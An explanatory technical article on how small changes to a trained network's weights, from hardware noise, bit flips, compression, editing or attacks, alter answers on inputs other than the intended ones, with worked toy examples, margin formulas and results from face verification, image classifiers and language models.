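# Off-target effects of small weight changes on neural network accuracy, and how to measure them

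## Weights, predictions and what counts as off-target

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, software runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. An image classifier may have millions of weights and a language model billions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every input.

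A neural network's weights can still change after training. Chips store them imperfectly, engineers compress them to save memory, developers edit them to correct an answer, and attackers alter them to cause a wrong one. A weight perturbation is any such change to a trained network's weights, whether random or chosen. Because a network uses the same weights for different inputs, a change made for one input can also alter the answers to others. Anyone who changes a network, or runs one on unreliable hardware, therefore needs to know which other answers change, by how much, and for whom. Engineers usually report average accuracy on a test set, which provides only part of this information.

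### From weights to an answer

Weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The list an inner layer produces for an input is called that input's feature vector. In a classifier, the final layer turns the last feature vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The classifier picks the answer with the highest logit. The decision margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest.

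A toy classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and only two features (real networks have hundreds or thousands). Its final layer has six weights: 1.5 and 0.5 for cat, 1.0 and 1.2 for dog, and −0.5 and 1.0 for fox. A photo with feature vector (2, 1) gets a cat logit of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, a dog logit of 3.2 and a fox logit of 0, so the classifier predicts cat with a margin of 0.3 over dog. We can now raise the first dog weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and run three photos through the network before and after the change.

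| Feature vector | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fox logit | Answer | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3.5 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 0 | cat → dog | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| (3, 0.5) | 4.75 | 3.6 → 4.2 | −1.0 | cat | 1.15 → 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 2.5 | 3.4 → 3.6 | 1.5 | dog | 0.9 → 1.1 |

Changing one weight moved the dog logit for all three photos. It moved most for the second photo, but the answer stayed the same because the margin was wide. The first photo had a thin margin, so a smaller change in the logit switched the answer from cat to dog. This is a new error if the photo shows a cat, but a correction if it shows a dog. Because new errors and corrections can cancel out, accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

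Some authors measure the margin from the correct class instead of the predicted class. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) subtract the highest competing logit from the logit of the true class, so the margin is negative whenever the network is wrong. The two definitions agree on inputs that the network gets right.

### Deciding whether two faces match

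A face verification system has to decide whether two images show the same person. Most of the people it compares do not appear in the training data, so there is no fixed list of classes to score. The network instead converts each image into a feature vector, and the system declares a match if the angle between the two vectors is smaller than a threshold. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) uses the face recognition system FaceNet for its experiments, which reduces the 76,800 numbers of an input image to 512 features. Training pushes images of one person into a narrow cone of directions and spreads the cones of different people apart. A space of 512 dimensions has room for a huge number of cones almost at right angles to one another.

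Such a system can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it accepts images of two different people as the same person, and in a false non-match, it rejects two images of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that a good setting for unlocking a phone might allow one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100,000. Official limits vary with the use. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, cites US federal identity guidelines that permit at most one false match in 10,000 and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The European Union's border system operates at one false match in 2,000 and requires a false non-match rate below 1%.

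A weight perturbation shifts the feature vectors and so changes the angles between them. The distance between a pair's angle and the threshold corresponds to the decision margin in a classifier. If a perturbation widens one person's cone of feature vectors, the system will start to reject genuine pairs of that person's images, while its decisions on everyone else's pairs may stay the same. If it moves two people's cones closer together, the system may accept an image of one and an image of the other as the same person.

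### Where weight changes come from

Hardware noise and faults are the first source of weight perturbations. Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and imprecise programming of the cells adds noise to the weights, as *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) explains. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) also models noise from reading the cells and the drift of stored values over time. In digital memory, the typical fault is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing devices among the causes. Cells can also stick permanently at one value, which is a common failure in some newer memory types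 according to *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026). Some hardware errors affect the arithmetic but not the stored weights, such as rounding when an analog chip converts currents back into digital numbers. These are not weight perturbations, although their symptoms can look the same.

Compression deliberately changes weights to save memory and time. Pruning sets some weights to zero, quantization rounds them to fewer bits, and low-rank approximation replaces a table of weights with a simpler one that approximates it. Evans and Tanner treat all three as weight perturbations. The weights, not chance, determine the rounding errors, which is why *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes quantization as structured noise.

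Deliberate weight edits are meant to improve some of a model's answers. Zehavi and colleagues describe how builders of face recognition systems often download a public model and retrain only its last layers on examples from their own task. Language-model developers can try a much narrower change, such as replacing a single outdated fact.

Attackers try to make a network's answers worse. Some want the network to fail in general, while others want it to fail on a few inputs they choose and behave normally otherwise.

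These purposes determine which inputs count as off-target. Target inputs are inputs whose answers the change is meant to alter, and off-target inputs are all inputs whose answers are meant to stay the same.

| Source of the change | Target inputs | Off-target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware noise and faults | none | all inputs |
| Compression | none | all inputs |
| Deliberate editing | questions about the edited fact, or inputs from the new task | everything else |
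| Attack on chosen inputs | the images, people or questions the attacker picked | everything else |
| Attack on the network as a whole | all inputs | none |

In model editing, the line between intended and off-target changes is partly a matter of judgement. If a developer updates the name of a company's chief executive, the model's answer to "Where was the company's chief executive born?" ought to change as well. A tester has to decide beforehand whether the edit should affect such questions, because that determines whether a changed answer counts as a success or as collateral damage.

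### Four meanings of "small"

People call a weight change small in several senses, and a change can be tiny in one sense and enormous in another.

In mathematical work, a "small" weight change most commonly means one whose total size is small. Evans and Tanner put all the weights into one vector $\theta$ and measure the perturbation $\Delta\theta$ by its norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes, $\|\Delta\theta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\Delta\theta_i)^2}$. Because the norm combines all the changes into one number, shifting each of 7 billion weights by 0.0001 gives about 8.4, the same as shifting one weight by 8.4 and leaving the rest alone.

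A change can also be measured relative to the weight it alters. A change of 0.01 is a 1% adjustment to a weight of 1.0 but doubles a weight of 0.01. Pruning changes every weight it removes by 100%, even when this adds little to the norm of the overall change.

A change can also be small in the sense that it alters few weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score. They took the weight's location from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* found that removing one such parameter can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Most weights have much less effect.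 According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, does only marginal harm.

The norm also doesn't predict which removals reduce accuracy. The largest weights in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, a model of similar size. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in Qwen, ARC-Easy accuracy stayed at 76.8%. Zeroing two super weights in OLMo-1B, a smaller change by norm, cut accuracy from 60.6% to 27.0%. In four other models they tested, zeroing the two largest weights had as little effect as in Qwen. Those models may still have a critical weight, because Yu's team found critical weights by looking for spikes in the network's internal values, not for large weights.

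Finally, one can count the bits flipped, though the effect of each flip depends on the storage format. An 8-bit integer weight runs from −128 to 127. Numbering its bits from zero, a flip of bit $j$ changes the integer by $2^j$ (*SANAI*, 2026), so the lowest bit moves the weight by one step and the sign bit moves it by 128, half its range, which is the most a single flip can do. A 32-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set a power of two, and 23 fraction bits. One flip in the exponent can multiply or divide the weight by $2^{2^k}$, where $k$ is the bit's position in that field. For example, flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 gives 0.50000006, while flipping its top exponent bit gives about $1.7\times10^{38}$. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) convert weights to 8 bits before some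 of their bit-flip experiments, partly to keep the effect of each flip bounded and predictable.

Extreme cases like this are uncommon among random flips, because only a few bits in each weight can produce them. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes exponent corruption as rare but potentially very large. Accuracy shows the same pattern. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a flip of the top exponent bit in 16-bit arithmetic left the language model Phi with 62.79% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, while flips at other positions left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. (Those faults affected the calculations, not the stored weights, but the number format is of the same kind.) For stored weights, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that, in one case, a random exponent flip in an early part of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight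 language model, reduced accuracy to 6%. In another case, flipping one bit, the smallest possible change by bit count, made a weight non-finite, so the norm of the change was not finite either.

### Accuracy, and for whom

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly. For face verification, *IDFace* (2025) defines it as the share of image pairs that the system decides correctly at a given threshold. Both are averages, so large classes dominate them. Suppose the animal classifier recognises all 20 foxes in a test set of 1,000 photos, and a perturbation then makes it call every fox a dog. Accuracy on foxes drops from 100% to zero, but overall accuracy drops by only two percentage points.

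Accuracy per class, or per person, exposes this, but measuring it requires enough test items for each. Counting errors per person is harder in verification, because a mismatched pair involves two people and a false match between them counts against both. The pairs are also not independent. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, points out that with $m$ people and one image of each there are $m(m-1)/2$ mismatched pairs, but every person appears in $m-1$ of them, so one face that resembles many others can produce false matches throughout the test. In his tests, which used images of products, landmarks, birds and similar subjects rather than faces, one standard way of setting the threshold from pairs let through up to 2.87 times the tolerated rate of false matches. Testers can also compute error rates by demographic group, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does. Under the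 US guidelines that Marshalkin cites, no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than that of the population overall.

Deliberate changes call for two separate figures. Benign accuracy is accuracy on inputs that the change was not aimed at. Attack success rate is the share of target inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. In one set of experiments, Zehavi and colleagues altered FaceNet 100 times, each time so that it would fail to match images of one randomly chosen person. The attack success rate averaged 97.41%. Benign accuracy fell from 99.35% to 99.32%, a difference of about two pairs on a standard test of 3,000 matched and 3,000 mismatched pairs. To keep the figures separate, they targeted only people who did not appear in that test.

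Their attack success rate covers pairs in which both images show the targeted person, and their benign accuracy covers pairs in which neither image does. Neither figure includes pairs that show the targeted person and somebody else. These pairs are off-target inputs, because the change was supposed to preserve their correct answer, "different people". They also involve the person whose cone the change disturbed.

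## How a weight change reaches other inputs

When one dog weight in the toy classifier rose by 0.2, each photo's dog logit rose by 0.2 times the photo's first feature. The same arithmetic applies to any weight change in a network's last layer, and an approximate version applies to changes in earlier layers.

### Changes to the last layer

Write the last layer's weights as a table $W$ with one row per answer and one column per feature. The logits for an input $x$ are then $z(x) = W\,h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is its feature vector. If the weights change from $W$ to $W + D$, the logits change by

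$$\Delta z(x) = D\,h(x).$$

Changing the last layer's weights by $D$ changes the logits for input $x$ by exactly $D\,h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the input's feature vector. This holds for changes of any size because the last layer only multiplies and adds. The same $D$ acts on every input, so inputs respond differently only if their feature vectors differ. If $D$ is random noise, we average $D\,h(x)$ over the possible draws of $D$. In face verification, the last layer outputs the feature vector instead of logits, so changing that layer changes the vector.

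Now suppose a developer wants to add a chosen list of numbers $u$ to the logits of one target input $t$. The smallest change that does this is

$$D = \frac{u\,h(t)^{\top}}{\|h(t)\|^2}.$$

Every row of this table is a multiple of the same list, $h(t)$, which makes it a rank-one change. Multiplying it by $h(t)$ gives $u$, as intended. Multiplying it by the feature vector of some other input gives

$$D\,h(x) = u\,\frac{h(t)\cdot h(x)}{\|h(t)\|^2},$$

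where the dot product $h(t)\cdot h(x)$ multiplies matching features and adds up the results. The edit therefore moves every other input's logits along the same $u$, in proportion to the overlap between its feature vector and the target's. If the two vectors have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

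For example, suppose a network ranks A first and B second for three inputs whose feature vectors have equal length. An edit lowers the target input's logit for A by 2 and raises its logit for B by 2, so A's lead over B shrinks by 4.

| Input | Cosine with target | A's lead before | Shift towards B | A's lead after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | A → B |
| First off-target input | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | A |
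| Second off-target input | 0.7 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | A → B |

An input's exposure is how much the weight change narrows the gap between its top answer and a rival. The answer changes when the exposure is larger than the decision margin, which is the size of that gap before the weight change. Both off-target inputs started with the same margin, but only the second input's answer changed, because its exposure was larger.

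Exposure has a direction as well as a size. The edit above widens the margin of an input whose answer is already B if the overlap is positive, and pushes that input towards A if the overlap is negative. If C narrowly beats E on an input, the margin between them doesn't change, because the edit changes neither logit. The answer then changes only if A or B rises above both. Evans and Tanner derive the same two conditions for an unchanged margin under low-rank approximation of the last layer. An input's margin doesn't change if its feature vector has no component in the directions that the compression discards, or if the difference between its two leading answers has none.

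### Changes to deeper layers

A change to an inner layer passes through the nonlinear functions of all the later layers before it reaches the logits. There is no equally simple exact formula for this, but for small changes there is a good approximation:

$$\Delta z(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ lists the changes to all the weights, and $J(x)$ is a table of gradients in which each entry is the rate at which one logit rises as one weight rises, with everything else held fixed. The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the change. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, says it requires the network to be differentiable around its current weights and its gradients to stay bounded. Ren argues that the first-order part dominates during one or a few small training steps but accepts that the dropped terms can matter over a long run.

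The approximation can fail when a weight change switches a unit on or off. Suppose an inner unit receives a sum of −0.3 for some input and replaces it with zero. A tiny change to the unit's incoming weights doesn't affect its output, so the gradient is zero, and the formula predicts no effect from a change of any size. But a change that raises the sum to 0.5 switches the unit on and changes the logits. This is why Evans and Tanner expect the approximation to work best when a change is small enough to leave mostly the same units on and off. The exponent bit flips and deleted super weights described earlier are far too large for the approximation.

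### Learning from one example

Most deliberate changes come from training. A gradient step on a target example $t$ moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss $L(t)$, a number measuring how wrong the network is on that example. If $m(x)$ is the decision margin of another input and $\eta$ is the step size, then

$$\Delta m(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla L(t).$$

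The effect of learning $t$ on $x$ thus depends on the inner product of two gradients. It is large when the two inputs rely on the same weights, and close to zero when they rely on different weights or when the positive and negative contributions from shared weights cancel.

Ren splits the effect into parts that are easier to interpret. For the standard classification loss, the logits of $x$ change by about

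$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\,K(x,t)\,\bigl(p(t)-y(t)\bigr), \qquad K(x,t)=J(x)J(t)^{\top}.$$

The last factor measures how much there is to learn. It is the gap between the network's probabilities for the target, $p(t)$, and the correct answer, $y(t)$, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The table $K$ measures how strongly the two inputs are coupled. If training adjusts only the last layer, the coupling reduces to the overlap $h(x)\cdot h(t)$, and the gradient step is exactly the kind of rank-one edit worked out above.

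In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024; a different Ren) tested whether feature overlap can predict which answers language models will lose. They corrected one wrong answer at a time by further training, then forecast which previously correct answers would become wrong, using only the overlap of last-layer feature vectors. They scored the forecasts with F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect forecast. Their baseline ignored the correction and flagged the examples the model lost most often.

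| Model | What training changed | Feature overlap (F1) | Baseline (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | last layer | 69.57 | 62.96 |
| BART0 | all layers | 43.26 | 55.75 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | last layer | 68.37 | 59.95 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | all layers | 12.74 | 48.43 |

Feature overlap gave better forecasts than the baseline when training changed only the last layer, and worse ones when training changed all the weights. On a larger FLAN-T5 with 3 billion weights, it did slightly worse than the baseline even for the last layer. The forecasts could not be exact, since each correction took 30 to 100 steps and the formula describes one, but the pattern matches the theory. When deeper weights change, the effect on other inputs depends on the overlap between gradients, which last-layer features approximate poorly. Computing those gradients for a language model takes a lot of computation, because it requires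 a separate pass through the network for every output position and every word in the vocabulary.

### Which inputs are most exposed

A weight change usually has the largest off-target effects on inputs that resemble the target. Training pushes a network to give similar inputs similar feature vectors, since they mostly need the same answer, and similar feature vectors overlap. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and little for dissimilar ones. For example, a step on a picture of an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat, and a step on a German shepherd should hardly change the prediction for a trailer truck. Nonlinear layers make local elasticity possible. A plain linear classifier lacks it, so a step on one input can strongly change the predictions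 for dissimilar inputs.

Ren shows the effect on handwritten digits. Training a model for one step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability it gave to "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed its predictions for an image of a 0.

Language models behave similarly. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The effect was much weaker but still present on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. The new word spread mainly when the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training. This is probably because training has to move the target's logits further when the word starts out improbable,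 which also moves the logits of every overlapping input further.

These examples don't separate overlap from other explanations, such as a model running out of room for new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a mixture of 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

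They then trained the model on invented facts, varying the number of facts and the kind of name. With realistic names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, the model lost more of its older knowledge as the number of facts grew. With random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", it lost almost nothing even after a million new facts. This suggests that capacity is not the main problem, because if it were, a million facts should have done damage with either kind of name.

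Kaplan and colleagues also found that limiting how far the weights moved did little to preserve accuracy on the older facts. Several such methods, including a penalty on distance from an earlier copy of the model, left that accuracy at 78–84%, against 78% for ordinary training. Penalising changes in the model's outputs instead kept it at 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts. This makes sense if exposure is what matters, because weight changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage depending on which feature vectors they overlap.

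However, how similar two inputs look to a person is only a rough guide to how much they overlap inside a network. In Ren's digit experiments, 6 was clearly coupled to 7, and 2 to 5, although neither pair looks alike. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested whether a training example has less influence on inputs that are further from it in meaning, and found exceptions in both simple image networks and a modern language model.

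Jin and Ren caught a dissimilar input being harmed. They corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods in public relations. The model then got a different task wrong. Asked whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, it had correctly answered "duplicates" and now answered "not duplicates". The logits show what happened:

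| Input | Logit for "not" | Logit for "duplicates" |
|---|---|---|
| Public relations question (target) | −6.05 → −9.43 | −6.24 → −10.02 |
| Weight-loss question (off-target) | −2.30 → −2.56 | −2.23 → −2.63 |

The correction sharply lowered the logits of both words on the target input, which did no harm because neither word was a plausible answer there. About a tenth of that drop carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were the leading candidates. This small carryover moved the gap between them by 0.14, which produced a new error because the margin had been only 0.07. A tester who checked only questions about public relations, or only the words involved in the correction, would have missed this error.

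Shared features can also link items for superficial reasons. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies rank-one edits of facts in language models. These edits include a term meant to preserve other knowledge. The term rescales the features before their overlap is measured but leaves the formula otherwise the same. Among 128 facts, most pairs had a rescaled overlap close to zero, and closer in larger models, but some overlapped strongly. In the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had an overlap of 1.00, so editing a fact about one in that layer would change the layer's output just as much for the other. In the smaller GPT2-Large, the Honda S2000 (a car) and Windows 2000 had an overlap of 0.41.

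Hu and colleagues attribute the high overlaps to related meanings. I think spelling is a better explanation, at least for these pairs, because they took each feature vector at the last token of the name, and the names in each pair end in the same characters. Either way, the coefficients predict a shift inside one layer, and whether the final answer changes still depends on the margin.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

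Evans and Tanner ask how small a weight change can be and still alter a given answer. For the last layer, the cheapest method is to lower the leading logit by half the margin and raise the runner-up by the other half, using the rank-one edit from above. If the margin is $\gamma$, the size of this change is

$$\|D\|_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\|h(x)\|}.$$

A weight change of exactly this size makes the two answers tie, and a slightly larger one changes the answer. The answer is easiest to change for inputs with small margins and feature vectors with large norms.

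In the toy classifier, the first photo had features (2, 1) and a margin of 0.3 for cat over dog. Its feature vector has length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so the smallest weight change that removes this margin has size 0.095, less than half the 0.2 used before. This change raises the two dog weights by 0.06 and 0.03 and lowers the two cat weights by the same amounts. It also reduces the margin of the second photo, which has features (3, 0.5), by 0.39, from 1.15 to 0.76. The second photo's margin falls by more than the target's 0.3 because its feature vector is longer. Even the smallest possible edit can therefore move an off-target input further than the target. The second photo's classification stayed the same only because its original margin was wide.

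The theory also covers edits that must leave other inputs' logits unchanged. To protect the earlier off-target input with a cosine of 0.7, the edit can use only the part of the target's feature vector that is perpendicular to the protected input's feature vector. That part is $\sqrt{1-0.7^2} \approx 0.71$ times as long as the full vector, so the edit has to be 1.4 times as large to have the same effect on the target. For a cosine of 0.99, it has to be about 7 times as large. If the target's feature vector is an exact linear combination of the protected ones, no last-layer change can move the target's logits and leave all the protected logits unchanged. Protecting a few known inputs therefore requires only a modestly larger edit unless they are near-copies of the target, but a larger edit may do more harm to unprotected inputs.

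For an inner layer, Evans and Tanner work backwards from the desired logits to find how far that layer's output has to move, then divide by the length of the layer's input to get the smallest weight change. This requires the later layers to be invertible near the current point. If they aren't, as with some common nonlinear functions, the method can still give a change that works, but it may not be the smallest. They checked the formula on a small five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. The formula gave a minimum change of 0.421 in the first layer and 0.104 in the fourth. They then trained one layer at a time to change the answer while penalising large changes. Every successful attempt used a change larger than the theoretical minimum, the closest being 0.110 in the fourth layer, and every failed attempt used a smaller one.

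A looser result applies to any architecture and to changes in many layers at once. Let $L_\theta$ be the greatest rate at which the logits can move per unit of weight change. An answer can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2.$$

For the last layer alone, $L_\theta$ is the length of the feature vector, and the bound matches the exact minimum. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) had already bounded how far a margin can move. However, its bounds for inner layers multiply worst cases across the later layers, and Evans and Tanner consider them far less precise.

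They tried the general bound on one image with a margin of 2.55, using a classifier they had deliberately trained to misclassify certain images after pruning. According to the bound, pruning 10% of the weights could move the margin by at most 1.61, which is too little to change the answer. From 11% upwards the bound no longer ruled out a change, but the answer didn't change until 17%. At that point the bound allowed a shift of 72.87, while the real shift was 5.38. Pruning evidently doesn't push the weights in the most damaging direction for this image, even in a network trained to be vulnerable to it. The guarantee below 11% is not certain either, because they estimated $L_\theta$ from the gradients at particular weight settings, and the rate could be higher between them.

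For large language models, the analysis uses the first-order approximation, which gives an estimate without a guarantee. In Phi-2, a model with 32 blocks of layers, it took a smaller change to alter the output in later layers than in earlier ones. The estimate suggested that low-rank approximation could cut the rank from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the tested samples. The more cautious general bound allowed a cut only to about 2,100. Both figures depend on the samples, because an input with a smaller margin or a longer feature vector would reduce the safe amount of compression.

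## Random noise and random hardware faults

A random perturbation has no target inputs, so every answer it changes is an off-target effect. If we know how the noise is distributed, we can estimate how many answers it will change and which inputs are most at risk.

### The chance that noise changes an answer

Suppose every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Let $m$ be the margin between an input's top answer and one rival, and let $\nabla m$ list the rates at which this margin changes with each weight. To first order, the margin shifts by the inner product of $\nabla m$ and the noise. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so the shift has mean zero and standard deviation $s\|\nabla m\|$. The rival overtakes the top answer if the shift is below $-m$, which happens with probability

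$$P(\text{answer changes}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m}{s\,\|\nabla m\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If only the last layer is noisy, the formula is exact for a single rival, and $\|\nabla m\|$ is $\sqrt2$ times the length of the feature vector. In the toy classifier, noise with $s = 0.1$ changes the first photo's answer from cat to dog 17% of the time. The second photo has a wider margin than the third (1.15 against 0.9), but its answer is more likely to change (0.37% against 0.22%) because its feature vector is longer.

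Suppose that in a larger network, $s\|\nabla m\|$ equals 1 for every input. The margin is 3 for 99% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 1%, which belong to a rare class. Among 100,000 inputs, the noise changes on average about 134 of the answers for the 99,000 common inputs and about 309 of the answers for the 1,000 rare ones. This is 0.44% of all answers but 31% of the rare class's answers.

The balance between the two groups depends on the amount of noise:

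| $s\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ | Common answers changed | Rare-class answers changed | All answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost none | 15.9% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 30.9% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 40.1% | 7.0% |

Reducing the noise from 1 to 0.5 removes almost two thirds of all changed answers but only half of those in the rare class. At the lowest noise level, nearly every changed answer belongs to the rare class. A small average effect can therefore occur alongside a large effect on a few inputs, and the damage is most concentrated when the average effect is smallest.

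The formula averages over many draws of the noise, but a chip may have only one draw, which then affects every input. If all the rare-class inputs had the same gradient, the noise would change every rare-class answer on 31% of chips and none on the rest. If the gradients were unrelated, it would change about 31% of the rare-class answers on nearly every chip. Real classes probably fall between these two cases, since similar inputs tend to have similar gradients.

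The formula also covers only one rival. With several rivals, the chance of a change can be as high as the sum of the separate chances. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is another chance for the answer to change. If each token of a 200-token answer independently had a 0.1% chance of changing, the answer would have an 18% chance of containing at least one change. Every token after the first change could then change as well.

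The first-order approximation becomes inaccurate as the noise grows. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). They ran the model on fixed texts with and without noise. Where the noise changed the most likely next token, they checked how often the first-order formula predicted the same new token.

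| Noise level $s$ | Changed tokens the formula reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

For this model, the approximation works well up to about 0.001 and is unreliable by 0.004. The test used fixed texts, so it does not measure how one changed token alters the rest of an answer.

### Measured noise sweeps

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues measured how Gaussian noise in the weights affects ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern), because analog chips have to fit all their weights into a fixed range of conductances. They averaged the results over 10 noise draws and three trained networks. They also trained networks with noise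 added to the weights, so that the networks could learn to tolerate it.

| Noise level in the test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained with noise of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 77.05% |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 76.24% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 75.15% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 70.96% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 61.36% |

With ordinary training, noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by about 2 points and noise of 0.05 lowers it by 23. The Gaussian formula predicts this accelerating loss, because when margins are wide, almost no answers change until the typical shift is a large fraction of the margin.

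Training with noise lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on a noiseless chip and raised it by more than 14 points at the two highest noise levels. At every noise level above zero, the best network had been trained with more noise than was used in the test. For weak noise, training against a single worst-case step in the weights worked even better than training with random noise.

Accuracy also depends on the particular random draw of noise. At a noise level of 0.03, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks varied between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, so two chips running the same network could easily differ by several points. Training with noise of 0.08 reduced the standard deviation to less than half a point.

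These accuracies are averages over 100 classes of equal size, so a class that fell from 79% to zero would lower the average by only 0.8 points. The 2-point loss at the lowest noise level could therefore reflect a slight drop in every class or a near-total loss of accuracy in two or three.

The same amount of noise can do more damage in some weights than in others. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether large weights are more sensitive. (Their "neurons" are individual weights.) They sorted the weights of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute value into ten equal groups and altered one group at a time, either by adding or subtracting a constant or by scaling the weights up or down. They made the same changes to a random tenth of the weights for comparison. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10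 with 10 classes and Mini-ImageNet with 100.

Chen and colleagues found that shifting the largest tenth of the weights by a constant did 3 to 9 times as much damage as shifting a random tenth. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a 5% disturbance sharply reduced accuracy, adding a constant to the smallest tenth did only a fifth as much damage as adding it to a random tenth. However, when they subtracted a constant from ResNet-18's weights on Mini-ImageNet, changing any of three groups of smaller weights did more damage than changing the largest group. Scaling the weights produced bigger differences, up to 29 times, but they point out that scaling moves large weights further than small ones.

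Only the ratios between the reported losses are usable in this study. Chen and colleagues present the losses as percentage points of accuracy, but they appear to be shares of the total loss. The eleven figures for each test add up to 100, and one loss on Mini-ImageNet is 72 points, which is impossible for a network that started at about 40% accuracy. The results also don't translate directly to Gaussian noise, because identical shifts to many weights can add up, whereas independent shifts partly cancel.

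### Noise that improves a model

Random noise can also raise a model's score. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 language models by adding Gaussian noise with $s = 0.005$ to the weights. They tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, none of the copies did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest, with 32 billion, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

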